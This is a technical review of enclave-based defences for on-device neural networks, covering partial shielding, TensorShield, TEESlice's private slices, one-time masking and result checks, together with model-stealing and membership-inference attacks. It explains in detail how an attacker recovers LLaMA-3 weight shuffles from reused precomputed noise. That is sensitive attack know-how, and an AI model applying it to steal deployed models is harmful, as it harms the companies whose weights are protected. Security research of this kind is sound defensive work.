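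A flaw in the attack seems a more likely explanation for the low accuracy than successful protection. Exposed weights can't leave an attacker worse off, because he can ignore them. Yet the attacker who copied 99% of ResNet34's weights reached 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the one in the second measurement, who copied no private weights, reached 26%. On UTKFace, the figures were 46% and 52%. Something in the attack probably broke, perhaps in the training or in the way it combined the two sets of weights. Rerunning the attack with other settings would help settle this, but neither version of the paper reports such a rerun.

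The AlexNet cases look different. SOTER and ShadowNet, which disguise their exposed weights, both resisted the attack unusually well on AlexNet with STL-10 and UTKFace. ShadowNet's surrogate reached 74% on UTKFace, which is 61% of the gap. Against the three designs without a disguise, the attack closed at least 83% of the gap in the same cases. This suggests that the attacker had trouble undoing the disguise. But the attacker undid ShadowNet's disguise perfectly on AlexNet with the CIFAR datasets, and Zhang and colleagues give no recovery rates for individual cases that would show what went wrong.

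A company would be unwise to count on such failures. The attacker can set aside a few of his labelled images to test the surrogate, and 14% agreement with the victim would show him that it had failed. He can then change the training settings and try again on the same labels without querying the victim again.

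## Would shielding more layers, or better chosen ones, be enough?

Shielding more layers usually stops the attack only once the enclave holds all or nearly all of the model. It is less clear whether shielding better chosen layers would be enough. TensorShield, a defence from 2025, nearly matched the protection of full shielding while hiding about 8% of one network's weights, but its designers tested it only against the standard attack.

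### The search for a cheapest safe setting

Zhang and colleagues treated the choice of how much to shield as an optimisation problem. If C is one possible setting of a design, the best setting C* is

C* = arg min Utility(C), subject to |Security(C) − Security_black| < Δ

Utility(C) is the share of the model's computation that runs in the enclave, so lower is better despite the name. Security(C) is the attack's accuracy under setting C, Security_black is the black-box baseline, and Δ is the tolerance. If the baseline is 20% and the tolerance is one point, the company wants the least enclave computation that keeps the surrogate's accuracy below 21%.

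The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which here means one multiplication or addition. A convolution takes

2 × c_in × k² × h × w × c_out

A layer's share of a network's computation can be very different from its share of the weights. A convolutional layer takes 2 × c_in × c_out × k² × h × w floating-point operations (FLOPs), where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels, k is the width of a filter, and h and w are the height and width of the output. In ResNet18, a convolution near the input might have 64 channels in and out and a 32 × 32 output, and one near the end 512 channels in and out and a 4 × 4 output. With 3 × 3 filters, each takes 75.5 million FLOPs, although the second has 64 times as many weights.

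Zhang and colleagues used FLOPs instead of delay because delay depends on the device, and they could not time every setting on every kind of enclave. They checked the substitute on an Intel SGX platform with three networks and three of the designs, and delay always rose with the share of FLOPs in the enclave.

FLOPs are a rougher guide on smaller devices because they leave out memory limits and the time spent moving data. In *SPOILER*, Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) timed DarkneTZ on an embedded board with 48 MB of secure memory, and shielding just two layers often exhausted that memory. On a phone-class board, Sun, Jiang and colleagues ran ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 images in 0.30 seconds with the whole model in the enclave. GroupCover, which disguises all the linear layers and sends them to the GPU, took about three times as long (0.93 seconds), even though it runs far fewer FLOPs in the enclave.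 Masking the data in transit took 0.40 of those seconds.

### How much the designs had to hide

For the designs that shield deep or shallow layers, Zhang and colleagues moved the boundary through the network one convolution or one block of layers at a time. For Magnitude and SOTER they raised the shielded fraction in seven steps, ending at 90% and then 100%. They reran the attacks at each setting and recorded the cheapest one that brought the attack down to the black-box level. (ShadowNet has no setting to vary.)

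| What the enclave holds | Share of FLOPs needed to stop stealing, 12 main cases | Main cases that needed the whole model | The same share, 8 further cases | Share needed to stop membership inference, 12 main cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep layers | 82% | 8 | 84% | 17% |
| Shallow layers | 95% | 11 | 91% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 6 | 70% | 56% |
| Random middle layers | 95% | 10 | 99% | 42% |

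In 35 of the 48 main searches, only shielding the whole model was enough. The 70% average for shielding the largest weights is misleadingly low because it includes results of 20% and 5% for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace. These were the two cases in which copying 99% of the weights gained the attacker almost nothing, so the attacks probably malfunctioned. Without them, the average is 88%.

The results also vary widely around the averages. Protecting AlexNet by shielding deep layers required running 100% of the computation in the enclave on CIFAR-10 but only 39% on STL-10. Both datasets consist of everyday photographs in ten classes, so nothing obvious about the task predicts the difference. ResNet18 needed 100% on STL-10 and 37% on UTKFace. A company can't reuse a safe setting from one model on another, and Li and colleagues repeat in the extended paper that each combination of model and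 dataset needs its own demanding search.

The computation needed to simulate attacks seems a weaker objection than they suggest, at least for a company with one model to ship. A simulated attack on CIFAR-10 typically trains on fewer than 500 images for 100 passes, about as much training as one pass over the full dataset. The victim model was trained for 100 passes over the full dataset, so each simulated attack adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

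A bigger problem is that the search uses the black-box baseline to measure safety, so if that baseline is too low, the search leads to too much shielding. Kang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with labels for 1% of the training data, and their black-box attacker reached 57.56% with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.88% in the 2023 benchmark. A partition that let the attacker reach 55% would pass against the newer baseline but fail the 2023 search by a wide margin. The shares in the table are therefore probably too high, but finding out by how much would require repeating the search.

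Even when measured against a higher baseline, the designs protect poorly at their usual settings. Across the nine combinations of network and dataset that Kang and colleagues tested, the attacker's surrogate recovered on average 93% of the gap between baseline and white-box accuracy against Serdab, and 89% against Magnitude. DarkneTZ protected better, with 65% recovered. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate recovered only a third of the gap against DarkneTZ, reaching 40.70% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 21.33% and a white-box result of 79.55%. The surrogate's accuracy rose as Kang and colleagues exposed a larger share of the private weights.

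### Why training data are easier to protect than the model

Membership inference, the attack on the training data, took much less shielding to stop. With deep layers in the enclave, shielding about 17% of the computation was enough on average, and none of the 12 main cases needed more than 24%.

The attack works because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In these experiments, the ResNet18 victim classified 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but only 61.69% of new ones. The attacker feeds his surrogate's confidence scores for an image to a second, small classifier, which predicts whether the image was in the victim's training set. He trains this classifier on separate data, where he knows which images a model was trained on. Half of the images used to test the attack came from the victim's training set, so random guessing would be right 50%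 of the time.

For membership inference, the surrogate has to reproduce the victim's outputs on particular images, and these seem to depend heavily on the deep layers. If the enclave holds those layers, the attacker must retrain them on his own query images instead of the victim's training set. For model stealing, the surrogate only has to do well on new images. The exposed early layers still help with that, because private training adapted their features to the task as a whole.

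VGG16 on CIFAR-100 is the clearest example. Against SOTER at its usual setting, membership inference was right 50.10% of the time, no better than guessing, but the stolen surrogate still classified 66% of new images correctly, compared with 73% for an unprotected copy. In the search over middle layers for the same network and dataset, shielding 0.1% of the computation stopped membership inference, while stopping theft took all of it. (The comparison is not exact, because Zhang and colleagues trained separate victims for the two attacks, with less data for membership inference.)

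Shielding the last layer alone did not always protect the training data. With only the last layer of ResNet18 in the enclave, Zhang and colleagues identified members of the CIFAR-100 training set with 81% accuracy, compared with 83% with no protection. They had to shield several deep layers to reduce the attack's accuracy to that of guessing.

### How TensorShield chooses what to hide

All the settings in the 2023 search followed a fixed rule, such as "the last few layers" or "the largest weights". TensorShield instead measures which parts of a finished model would help a thief most. It works on tensors, which here means the block of weights belonging to a single convolution or other linear layer. Sun, Jiang and colleagues give tensor k the score

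I_k = [(1/n) Σ (∂L/∂w_i) Δw_i] × [1 − cos(f(victim_k), f(public_k))]

The first bracket estimates how much the tensor contributed to learning the task. L is the training loss, w_i is one of the tensor's n weights and Δw_i is that weight's latest change during training. Each product approximates the effect of that change on the loss. Dividing by n stops a tensor from scoring highly just because it has many weights.

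The second bracket compares the victim with the public model using Grad-CAM (the function f), which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that matter to the network's decision. If the two maps have the same pattern, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero. An attacker can get something close to a tensor with that score from the public model, so hiding it would achieve little.

Suppose tensor A has a contribution of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95, and tensor B has a contribution of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.24, so TensorShield would hide B first, although A did more to reduce the loss.

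To decide how many tensors to hide, Sun, Jiang and colleagues simulate the theft by shielding the highest-scoring tensors and running the usual attack on the rest. They want the surrogate's accuracy to stay within one point of what it reaches under full shielding. Running every simulation to the end would be slow, so they judge each one by how high the surrogate's loss starts and how fast it falls over at most 20 passes through the query images. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, hiding the top nine tensors gave nearly the same early loss curve as hiding everything, but hiding seven did not. Once a set of tensors passes, they reduce the protected fraction within each tensor until they reach the limit.

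For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield hid about 8% of the weights, from both shallow and deep tensors. DarkneTZ, set to shield four deep layers, hid more than 85% of the same network's weights and still failed to stop the attack. An older method, which ranks tensors only by their contribution to training, had to hide far more weights than TensorShield to reach the same protection. The published differences between the two imply that the older method hid about 25% of the weights on average and TensorShield about 7%.

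### What TensorShield achieved

Besides holding stealing accuracy to 1.03 times the black-box baseline, TensorShield held membership inference to 1.00 times. These are the times for one run of ResNet18 on the phone-class board, next to GroupCover and Occlumency, a system that runs the whole model in the enclave:

| | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlumency | 0.299 s | 1.368 s | 3.821 s |
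| GroupCover | 0.926 s | 1.083 s | Out of memory |
| TensorShield | 0.124 s | 0.628 s | 0.863 s |

TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as Occlumency and 5.9 times as fast as GroupCover across the networks and datasets. On a Raspberry Pi, where it had no GPU to use, it was only 2.1 and 1.7 times as fast, respectively.

In these results, TensorShield shields critical tensors in two ways. It puts a tensor in the enclave if that is faster, and otherwise disguises it and sends it to the untrusted processor. It used the enclave for the small CIFAR-100 images but relied on disguise for the larger images in the other two columns, so the protection in those cases is only as strong as the disguise.

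### Does this overturn the 2023 finding?

The 2023 search doesn't directly answer this question, because it never tried choosing what to shield by how much each tensor differed from the public model. The figures of 8% and 82% aren't comparable either, since the first is a share of the weights and the second is a share of the computation. A convolution near the input, for example, has few weights but uses each of them at many positions in the image.

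The two sets of results are still hard to reconcile. In the 2023 search on ResNet18, shielding a random 90% of the layers was not enough on any of the four datasets, so even the remaining tenth helped the attacker. TensorShield leaves about 92% of a ResNet18's weights exposed and reports almost no benefit to the attacker. Its score may identify the few tensors that matter, but the benchmark's low baseline explains the difference at least as well, because it makes any exposure look harmful.

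The more serious doubt about TensorShield is whether it was tested against a strong enough attack. Sun, Jiang and colleagues rightly assume that the attacker knows the full protection strategy, but in their experiments he doesn't use that knowledge and runs the same attack, with the same settings, as he would against DarkneTZ. They also used this kind of attack to select the tensors, so the final test mainly confirms that the selection works against the kind of attack used to make it.

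An adaptive attacker could freeze the weights he had copied and train only the missing ones. For ResNet18, he would then have to fit about 900,000 weights instead of 11 million, with no extra queries. He could also lower the learning rate to preserve the good weights he starts with. The shortcut in the selection step is especially sensitive to the training procedure, because a loss that falls slowly under one procedure may fall quickly under another. These possibilities don't show that TensorShield would fail, but 1.03 is the result for only one attack, and another might do better.

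Disguising only some of the tensors may also help the attacker find them. According to *MirageNet* (2026), ordinary weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and partly disguised ones produce irregularities. The attacker can use these irregularities to pick out suspicious weights, then compare them with public ones and try to undo the disguise. Whether this works on TensorShield depends on the transformation it uses, but an attacker who knows its strategy should at least be able to tell which tensors to work on.

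Other designs also use measurements to choose what to shield. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes SecureQNN, which goes through a model layer by layer to find the sensitive ones. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large models fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of added weights and the only part trained on the private data. Earlier designs kept every adapter in the enclave, which required a lot of slow traffic to and from it. AegisGuard adds noise during training, ranks the adapters by their effect on model stealing, then shrinks the most sensitive ones and shields only those. Attackers' surrogate models reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding, and AegisGuard cut delay by a factor of two to three.

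AegisGuard takes a smaller risk than TensorShield. If its ranking is wrong, the attacker gains some private adapters, but everything else he can read is the public model. With TensorShield, private training has changed nearly everything outside the enclave, and the company has to rely on the score to decide which of those changes are worthless to the attacker.

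## How do private slices trained for the enclave work?

Private slices are small modules that a company attaches to a public network and trains on its own data, leaving the public network unchanged. The enclave holds the slices and the GPU runs most of the public network, so an attacker can read only weights that are already public. Zhang and colleagues proposed this design, TEESlice, in the same paper as their benchmark and report protection close to that of hiding the whole model.

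### Partition first, then train

The benchmark's five designs and TensorShield all choose what to hide after fine-tuning has spread private information through every layer. With TEESlice, the company first chooses which weights to shield, then trains only those. Training doesn't change the exposed weights, so they can't contain anything private. AegisGuard starts from the same division. *Gecko* (2026) also uses it, but without an enclave. The user runs a frozen public encoder, and the company's server runs the private part on encrypted data.

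Schlögl and Böhme published a forerunner of this idea, eNNclave, in 2020. It takes its early layers from a public model and keeps all the private parameters in the last layers. Zhang and colleagues tested a version with only the last layer private and measured an average accuracy loss of 34%, so they left eNNclave out of their benchmark. Some loss is unsurprising, because training only the last layer just reweights features that the public model already computes.

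The 34% figure for eNNclave's loss is doubtful, though. Zhang and colleagues also say eNNclave's loss is about ten times TEESlice's, but they report an average loss of 0.34% for TEESlice, which would make the ratio a hundred. Either the 34% should be 3.4% or the ratio is wrong.

### Building the slices

The public network, or backbone, was a ResNet18 in all the image experiments, even when the victim it replaced was an AlexNet or a VGG16. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds its own output into a later layer, along with that layer's usual input. At first there is a slice for every pair of layers one or two steps apart. A chain of four layers would start with five slices, running from layer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4.

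A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. That ratio would fit a slice made of one 1 × 1 convolution and a ResNet block made of two 3 × 3 convolutions. With 512 channels throughout, the slice would have about 262,000 weights and the block about 4.7 million.

The network multiplies each slice's output by an importance factor, α, before passing it on. If a slice produces 2.0 and its α is 0.05, the next layer receives only 0.1 from it. Training adjusts the factors together with the slices' weights, using a loss that penalises complexity as well as mistakes. This technique comes from NetTailor, a 2019 method by Morgado and Vasconcelos for adapting a public network to new tasks. NetTailor was not designed for enclaves, and it leaves a large number of slices.

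The resulting model is about as accurate as the victim but too big for an enclave, so the company has to thin it out. It first removes every slice whose α is below a starting threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.05. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Measure the model's accuracy.
2. If the accuracy is above 99% of the victim's, save a copy of the model and remove the few slices with the smallest α.
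3. Train the model further, whether or not step 2 removed anything.

For a victim with 80% accuracy, the threshold is 79.2%. If a removal lowers the model's accuracy below that, the following rounds only train it, and removals resume if the accuracy recovers. At the end, the company ships the last copy it saved. Zhang and colleagues spent half of the victim's training time on the initial training and half on the thinning, so a sliced model takes no longer to train than an ordinary one.

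Three of the 12 main results break the 1% limit. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the victim's accuracy was 79.94% and the sliced model's was 76.79%, although the loop shouldn't have saved any model with an accuracy at or below 79.14%. The loop may have measured accuracy on different images from those in the final test, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The loop never simulates an attack, which is its main advantage over the searches for a safe setting in the older designs. Keeping too many slices slows the model but doesn't expose anything. The choice of slices depends on the private data, so an attacker who worked out their positions could learn at most one bit per candidate slice. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the positions.

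### Sending data to the GPU under a mask

When the model runs, the enclave computes the slices and the backbone's non-linear layers, and the GPU computes the backbone's linear layers. Data therefore pass between the two throughout the network.

The backbone's weights are public, but the data passing through it include the slices' outputs. As with ShadowNet, an attacker who saw a shielded linear layer's true inputs and outputs could solve for its weights (for a layer with 512 inputs, 512 independent observations would be enough). Li and colleagues point out that if the enclave computes several layers in a row, the attacker can instead train a copy of them on the recorded input-output pairs.

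TEESlice prevents this with a one-time mask, a technique it takes from Slalom. The enclave rounds each number to eight bits, adds a random mask r and keeps the remainder after division by a prime p:

h_e = (h + r) mod p

The GPU applies its linear layer g to h_e and returns the result. The enclave then subtracts the effect of the mask:

g(h) = (g(h_e) − g(r)) mod p

Suppose the layer has a single weight of 3, the input is 5, the mask is 254 and the prime is 257.

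- The enclave adds 5 and 254 to get 259, which leaves a remainder of 2. The GPU receives the 2.
- The GPU multiplies it by 3 and returns 6.
- The mask's effect is 3 × 254 = 762, which leaves a remainder of 248.
- The enclave computes 6 − 248 = −242 and adds 257 to get 15, which is 3 × 5.

The subtraction has to be modular, like the addition. Without the final step of adding 257, the enclave would end up with −242.

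If all masks are equally likely, the attacker learns nothing about the input from the 2, because every input has exactly one mask that would produce 2. An input of 5 needs a mask of 254, an input of 6 needs 253, and so on. This protection fails if the enclave reuses a mask. If it also used 254 for an input of 9, the GPU would receive 6, and the difference between 6 and 2 is the difference between the two inputs.

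The prime must also be larger than any output the layer can produce. In the example, an input of 100 should give 300, but the enclave would recover 43 because 300 wraps around at 257. Zhang and colleagues recommend a large prime but give the formal condition as p > 2⁸, which is large enough for the eight-bit inputs but not for the outputs. A 3 × 3 filter over 512 channels adds up 4,608 products. If the weights are also eight-bit numbers, the total can reach about 300 million. The prime 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, would be enough.

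### Checking the GPU's answers

The attacker controls the GPU, so he can also return false results. Li and colleagues warn that he could change the GPU's outputs slightly, watch how the data leaving the enclave change in response, and gradually infer what is hidden inside.

Repeating the GPU's work inside the enclave would defeat the purpose of using a GPU. TEESlice instead uses a check that Freivalds published in 1977. For a layer with weights W, the company picks a random vector s and computes W s in advance. When the GPU returns a result y for an input h, the enclave tests whether

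y · s = h · (W s)

If h = (1, 1), W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and s = (2, 5), the correct result is h W = (4, 6), and the left side is 4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 38. The stored vector W s is (12, 26), so the right side is 12 + 26 = 38. If the GPU returned (4, 7) instead, the left side would be 43 and the enclave would reject the result.

The saving is large for layers of realistic size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications to recompute but only 2,000 to check.

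The vector s has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could return (9, 4), which is wrong but also gives 38. Without s, the attacker has to guess. Tramèr and Boneh show that the chance of any false result passing is at most n/|S|^k, where n is the number of layers, |S| is the number of values each entry of s can take and k is the number of checks per layer. With 20 layers, a million possible values and two checks per layer, the bound is one in 50 billion.

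This bound assumes the enclave checks every layer on every run. Zhang and colleagues describe the checks as periodic, so an attacker who tampers only occasionally might get some false results past them.

### Slices for language models

Li and colleagues adapted the design to large language models by using LoRA, a common type of adapter, for the slices. LoRA leaves a linear layer unchanged and adds two thin layers beside it. The first reduces the input from d numbers to r numbers, where r is much smaller than d, and the second expands it back to d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the pair has about 66,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original layer.

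The importance factors were hard to train in such large models, so Li and colleagues rank the LoRA slices by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. The loop for removing slices is otherwise much the same.

The mask is a bigger problem, because attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to each other, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the enclave masks both, the GPU computes

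(x_q + r_q)(x_k + r_k) = x_q x_k + x_q r_k + r_q x_k + r_q r_k

The enclave needs only the first term on the right. It can compute the last term in advance, but the middle two depend on the user's input, and computing them takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave was meant to offload.

Li and colleagues get round this by replacing some of the attention modules with "linear attention", which only multiplies inputs by fixed weights and so works with the mask. Linear attention is less accurate, and replacing every module would harm the model considerably. During training, each module therefore produces a mixture:

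β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

The loss includes the sum of all the β values, which pushes the model towards linear attention wherever that does little harm. After training, the company replaces the modules whose β is small. The remaining modules still contain products that the mask can't protect, so they would presumably have to run in the enclave. The replacements have their own weights, which are safe to expose only if the company hasn't trained them on private data.

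### Where the masks come from

Each mask needs a matching correction, g(r), which takes as much work to compute as the layer itself. The enclave therefore saves time only if it has the corrections in advance. It can compute them while the device is idle, or the company can compute them on a server and send them.

In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the enclave can regenerate the masks from a short secret seed instead of storing them. It also needs the corrections, which stay encrypted in ordinary memory or on disk until the enclave loads them.

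The corrections take up a lot of space. A layer with 64 channels and a 32 × 32 output needs 65,536 of them per image, or about 262 kB at four bytes each. At 30 images a second, that one layer would use about 28 GB an hour. Preparing the corrections on the device is also slow. On Zhang and colleagues' desktop PC, the enclave could run a whole ResNet18 on fewer than eight images a second, so a second of idle time would prepare masks for roughly eight images.

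Several of the paper's reviewers doubted the security of the masks and worried that heavy use over a long period would exhaust the supply, adding overhead that the paper's speed tests don't include. They recommended publication anyway, because several earlier systems had used such masks and nobody had decisively shown them to be insecure or impractical.

Zhang and colleagues replied that the encryption is provably secure because the enclave never reuses a mask. They suggested that the company install a modest batch of masks at the start and that the device request more when, say, less than 5% remain.

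The reply on security is sound as long as real implementations follow the rule. The reply on supply is weaker, because sending masks in batches doesn't reduce the total number needed. That may not matter for an app that classifies a few photographs a day, but it would matter for one that analyses live video. A device that depends on mask deliveries also can't work offline indefinitely.

### What an attacker learns from reused noise

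Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that it is unsafe to avoid this overhead by storing a few masks with their corrections and mixing them to make new ones.

The enclave stores K secret noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, and their products with W, n₁W to n_K W. For each query, it combines the vectors into a mask using random coefficients. Combining the products with the same coefficients gives the correction, so the enclave never has to multiply by W.

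Using stored vectors saves a lot of time on a large model. In LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, computing one correction from scratch takes the enclave more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds for each token (word fragment) the model produces. With ten stored vectors, it takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. In a full test with a 128-token prompt, the first token appeared after 3.6 seconds with the stored vectors and 187 seconds without them.

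However, masks built this way aren't fully random. With ten stored vectors, every mask is a mixture of the same ten directions, even if it contains thousands of numbers. An attacker who has seen about ten masks knows all the directions and can cancel any later mask.

Saini and colleagues demonstrated this on TransLinkGuard, a design for language models that stores the weights on the GPU in a secret shuffled order. The enclave masks the data and shuffles it to match the weights. Anyone who discovers the shuffles can put the weights back in order and no longer needs the enclave.

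Suppose the enclave has stored a single noise vector, which becomes (1, 2) after shuffling. Every mask the attacker sees is then a multiple of it, such as (3, 6) or (5, 10). He can observe the masks alone by feeding the enclave zeros. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives zero for every mask, so the same calculation removes the mask from anything else he sends.

He now feeds the enclave (1, 0), and it happens to use the mask (4, 8). If the shuffle keeps the two positions in order, he sees (5, 8), and his calculation gives 2. If it swaps them, he sees (4, 9), and the calculation gives −1. He can therefore identify the shuffle from the result without knowing the mask.

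The full attack on LLaMA-3 8B works the same way, using ten queries to learn the noise and one more for each of the 14,336 positions. Recovering one layer's shuffle took about six minutes, compared with about 101 minutes for a layer of the 405-billion-weight LLaMA-3.1. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Unlike the attack on ShadowNet, this one doesn't need a public model to compare with.

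Storing more vectors didn't help, since the attack time rose only in proportion to their number. Mixing a random subset of the vectors each time forced the attacker to collect more samples, but the attack always succeeded once he had enough.

### Which designs this affects

The published form of SOTER uses a fixed basis of this kind, and so does TSQP, a 2025 design for networks with low-precision weights. Both use it to check the GPU's results, not to hide data. The enclave mixes the real inputs with test inputs whose answers it already knows. In SOTER, each test input is a combination of ten stored vectors.

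An attacker who records two separate sets of traffic can look for the directions both sets share, which are those of the test inputs. The attacker can then process the test inputs correctly and falsify the results for everything else. This defeats the check but doesn't by itself reveal any weights.

The case against TransLinkGuard depends more on an assumption. Saini and colleagues attacked a simulated version to which they had added a fixed basis, arguing that no practical system could avoid using one on a large model. They make the same argument about ShadowNet, GroupCover and TEESlice.

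The attack doesn't work on TEESlice as Zhang and colleagues specified it, because each mask is new and shares no structure with the others. If a company took the shortcut to save time, TEESlice would probably be vulnerable too, although Saini and colleagues didn't test this. The attacker could run the same picture through the model repeatedly. The data under the masks would be identical each time, so subtracting one transmission from another would leave only the difference between their masks. About ten such differences would reveal a basis of ten vectors. The attacker could then cancel the masks, recover nearly all of the data passing to the GPU and, with enough of it, start solving for the slices.

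Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could supply single-use noise, but note that the device would then depend on its network connection. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed nearly the same arrangement in their reply to the reviewers. For small image networks, the enclave might not need a server if it prepared masks when idle, but for a large language model, preparing them would take seconds per token.

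## How close do private slices come to hiding the whole model?

In the published tests, private slices protect a model nearly as well as hiding all of it. Against TEESlice, the benchmark's attack closed on average about 8% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines, compared with 78% to 93% for the five older designs. That 8% probably comes from the attacker's choice of surrogate rather than from anything the slices leak. The main drawback is lost speed. A sliced ResNet18 ran only about a fifth as fast as an unprotected one on the GPU, though six to nine times as fast as one held entirely in the enclave.

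### The attack on sliced models

Zhang and colleagues attacked TEESlice with the same query budget, networks and datasets as the other designs. The attacker knew which public backbone the company had used and where each slice was. He copied the backbone, which contained nothing private, added slices in the same places and trained the resulting model on the victim's labels.

The surrogate's relative accuracy averaged 1.23 in the 12 main cases and 1.45 in the eight additional ones. Li and colleagues pool all 20 cases and report an average of 1.32. The best of the older designs averaged 3.85.

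The averages hide large differences between datasets. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 10.90%, which is below the black-box baseline of 15.41%. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it reached 30.87% against a baseline of 14.62%, so the attacker more than doubled his accuracy. His share of the gap was

(30.87 − 14.62) / (92.95 − 14.62) = 16.25 / 78.33 ≈ 21%

This table gives the same share for every case, calculated from the published accuracies. A negative number means the attacker did worse than the baseline.

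| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | −9% | −5% | 15% | 9% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | −7% | 11% | 14% |
| ResNet34 | 18% | −10% | 20% | 6% |
| VGG16 | 21% | −2% | 20% | 6% |
| VGG19 | 16% | 2% | 23% | 1% |

The most successful of these attacks, on VGG19 with STL-10, produced a copy that classified only 36% of images correctly, compared with 90% for an unprotected model.

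Membership inference was right for exactly 50.00% of images in all 20 cases. Accuracy would normally vary slightly around 50%, so the attacker's classifier had probably learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image, half of which were training images.

The attacker's altered images fooled the victim between 1% and 27% of the time, less often than under full shielding in 16 of the 20 cases. These figures may not apply to the model on the device, because Zhang and colleagues may have tested the images on the original victim. They found that the images usually worked best when the surrogate had the original victim's architecture, such as VGG16, even though a device protected by TEESlice runs a sliced ResNet18.

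### Why the attacker sometimes beats the baseline

The surrogate's architecture is a likely reason the attacker beat the baseline in 15 cases. The exposed weights can't explain it, because private data never changed them. The black-box attacker trained a surrogate with the victim's architecture, such as a VGG16 against a VGG16, while the attacker facing TEESlice always trained a ResNet18 with slices. If a public ResNet18 adapts better than a public VGG16 to a few hundred CIFAR-10 labels, the TEESlice attacker would score higher without having learned anything from the device, and a black-box attacker could choose ResNet18 too.

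The choice of backbone isn't the whole explanation. Even when the victim was a ResNet18, the attacker reached 31.40% on CIFAR-10, compared with a baseline of 19.88%. The added slices may have made the surrogate easier to train, or the two attacks may have differed in some unreported setting.

Zhang and colleagues also tried attackers with different knowledge. One knew only the backbone and trained a plain ResNet18. Another, the source of the second measurement of the black-box baseline, knew the original victim's architecture. Zhang and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since the device no longer contains that architecture. These are the surrogates' average accuracies over the five networks:

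| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box baseline | 16% | 13% | 19% | 46% |
| TEESlice, attacker knows backbone and slices | 26% | 10% | 31% | 50% |
| TEESlice, attacker knows only the backbone | 24% | 17% | 33% | 52% |
| TEESlice, attacker knows the victim's architecture | 22% | 12% | 32% | 51% |
| White-box baseline | 91% | 73% | 86% | 90% |

The most useful comparison is the attacker who knew only the backbone and was in effect a black-box attacker who happened to choose ResNet18. Knowing where the slices were didn't help, since the attacker who had that information scored about two points lower on average.

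His results against the five sliced models are further evidence that the published baseline is too low, at least on STL-10. He reached between 32.5% and 32.8% on that dataset, while the black-box attacker on ResNet18 started from the same kind of public network and reached only 21.7%. The black-box attacker's labels came from the original victim instead of a sliced model, but the two models were almost equally accurate. The five results are so close together that chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point difference, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

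Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the differences between surrogates. They suspect that attackers who used the victim's architecture often did worse because most victims had less capacity than ResNet18. This fits the results for AlexNet and for ResNet34, the one larger ResNet, whose architecture gave the best surrogate on all four datasets. It doesn't fit the results for VGG16 or VGG19, which have more weights than ResNet18.

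### Attacks with up to 30,000 queries

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with 12 query budgets between 50 and 30,000 to see whether TEESlice would fail against an attacker with far more labels. The largest budget equals 60% of CIFAR-100's training set. This comparison is fairer than the main one because they used the same surrogate architectures against TEESlice and against full shielding. The results were very similar. For example, a plain ResNet18 surrogate did only 0.76% better against TEESlice than against full shielding.

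They compared the two sets of results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within each pair of results by size, ignoring their signs. It then compares the total rank of the pairs in which the attacker did better against TEESlice with the total for the pairs in which he did worse. If neither defence is systematically weaker, the totals should be similar. The p-value was 0.81, so chance alone would produce totals at least this unequal 81% of the time.

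Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between the defences, but a high p-value can't establish that. The test can miss a real difference if there are few pairs, if the results are noisy, or if TEESlice is weaker at some budgets and stronger at others, because the differences then cancel out. To show that the defences are equivalent, they would need to decide how large a difference matters, say two percentage points, and show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit. They don't publish such a range. The results they show are for CIFAR-100, the dataset on which TEESlice had done best against the standard attack.

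On the 20 pairs in the main benchmark, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.01, with the attacker doing better against TEESlice. This p-value overstates the evidence because many pairs share a dataset and so aren't independent. Even so, the difference appears when the attackers use different surrogates and disappears when they use the same ones, as expected if the surrogate causes it.

The best argument that TEESlice matches full shielding is its design rather than these statistics. As long as the enclave and the masks remain secure, a better way of training the surrogate would help the attacker just as much against a fully hidden model.

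### How much accuracy the company loses

Each cell in this table gives the original victim's accuracy followed by that of the sliced model that replaced it:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 83.7 → 86.4% | 56.5 → 62.0% | 76.5 → 80.2% | 89.4 → 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.5 → 93.7% | 79.9 → 76.8% | 87.5 → 86.2% | 87.0 → 88.2% |
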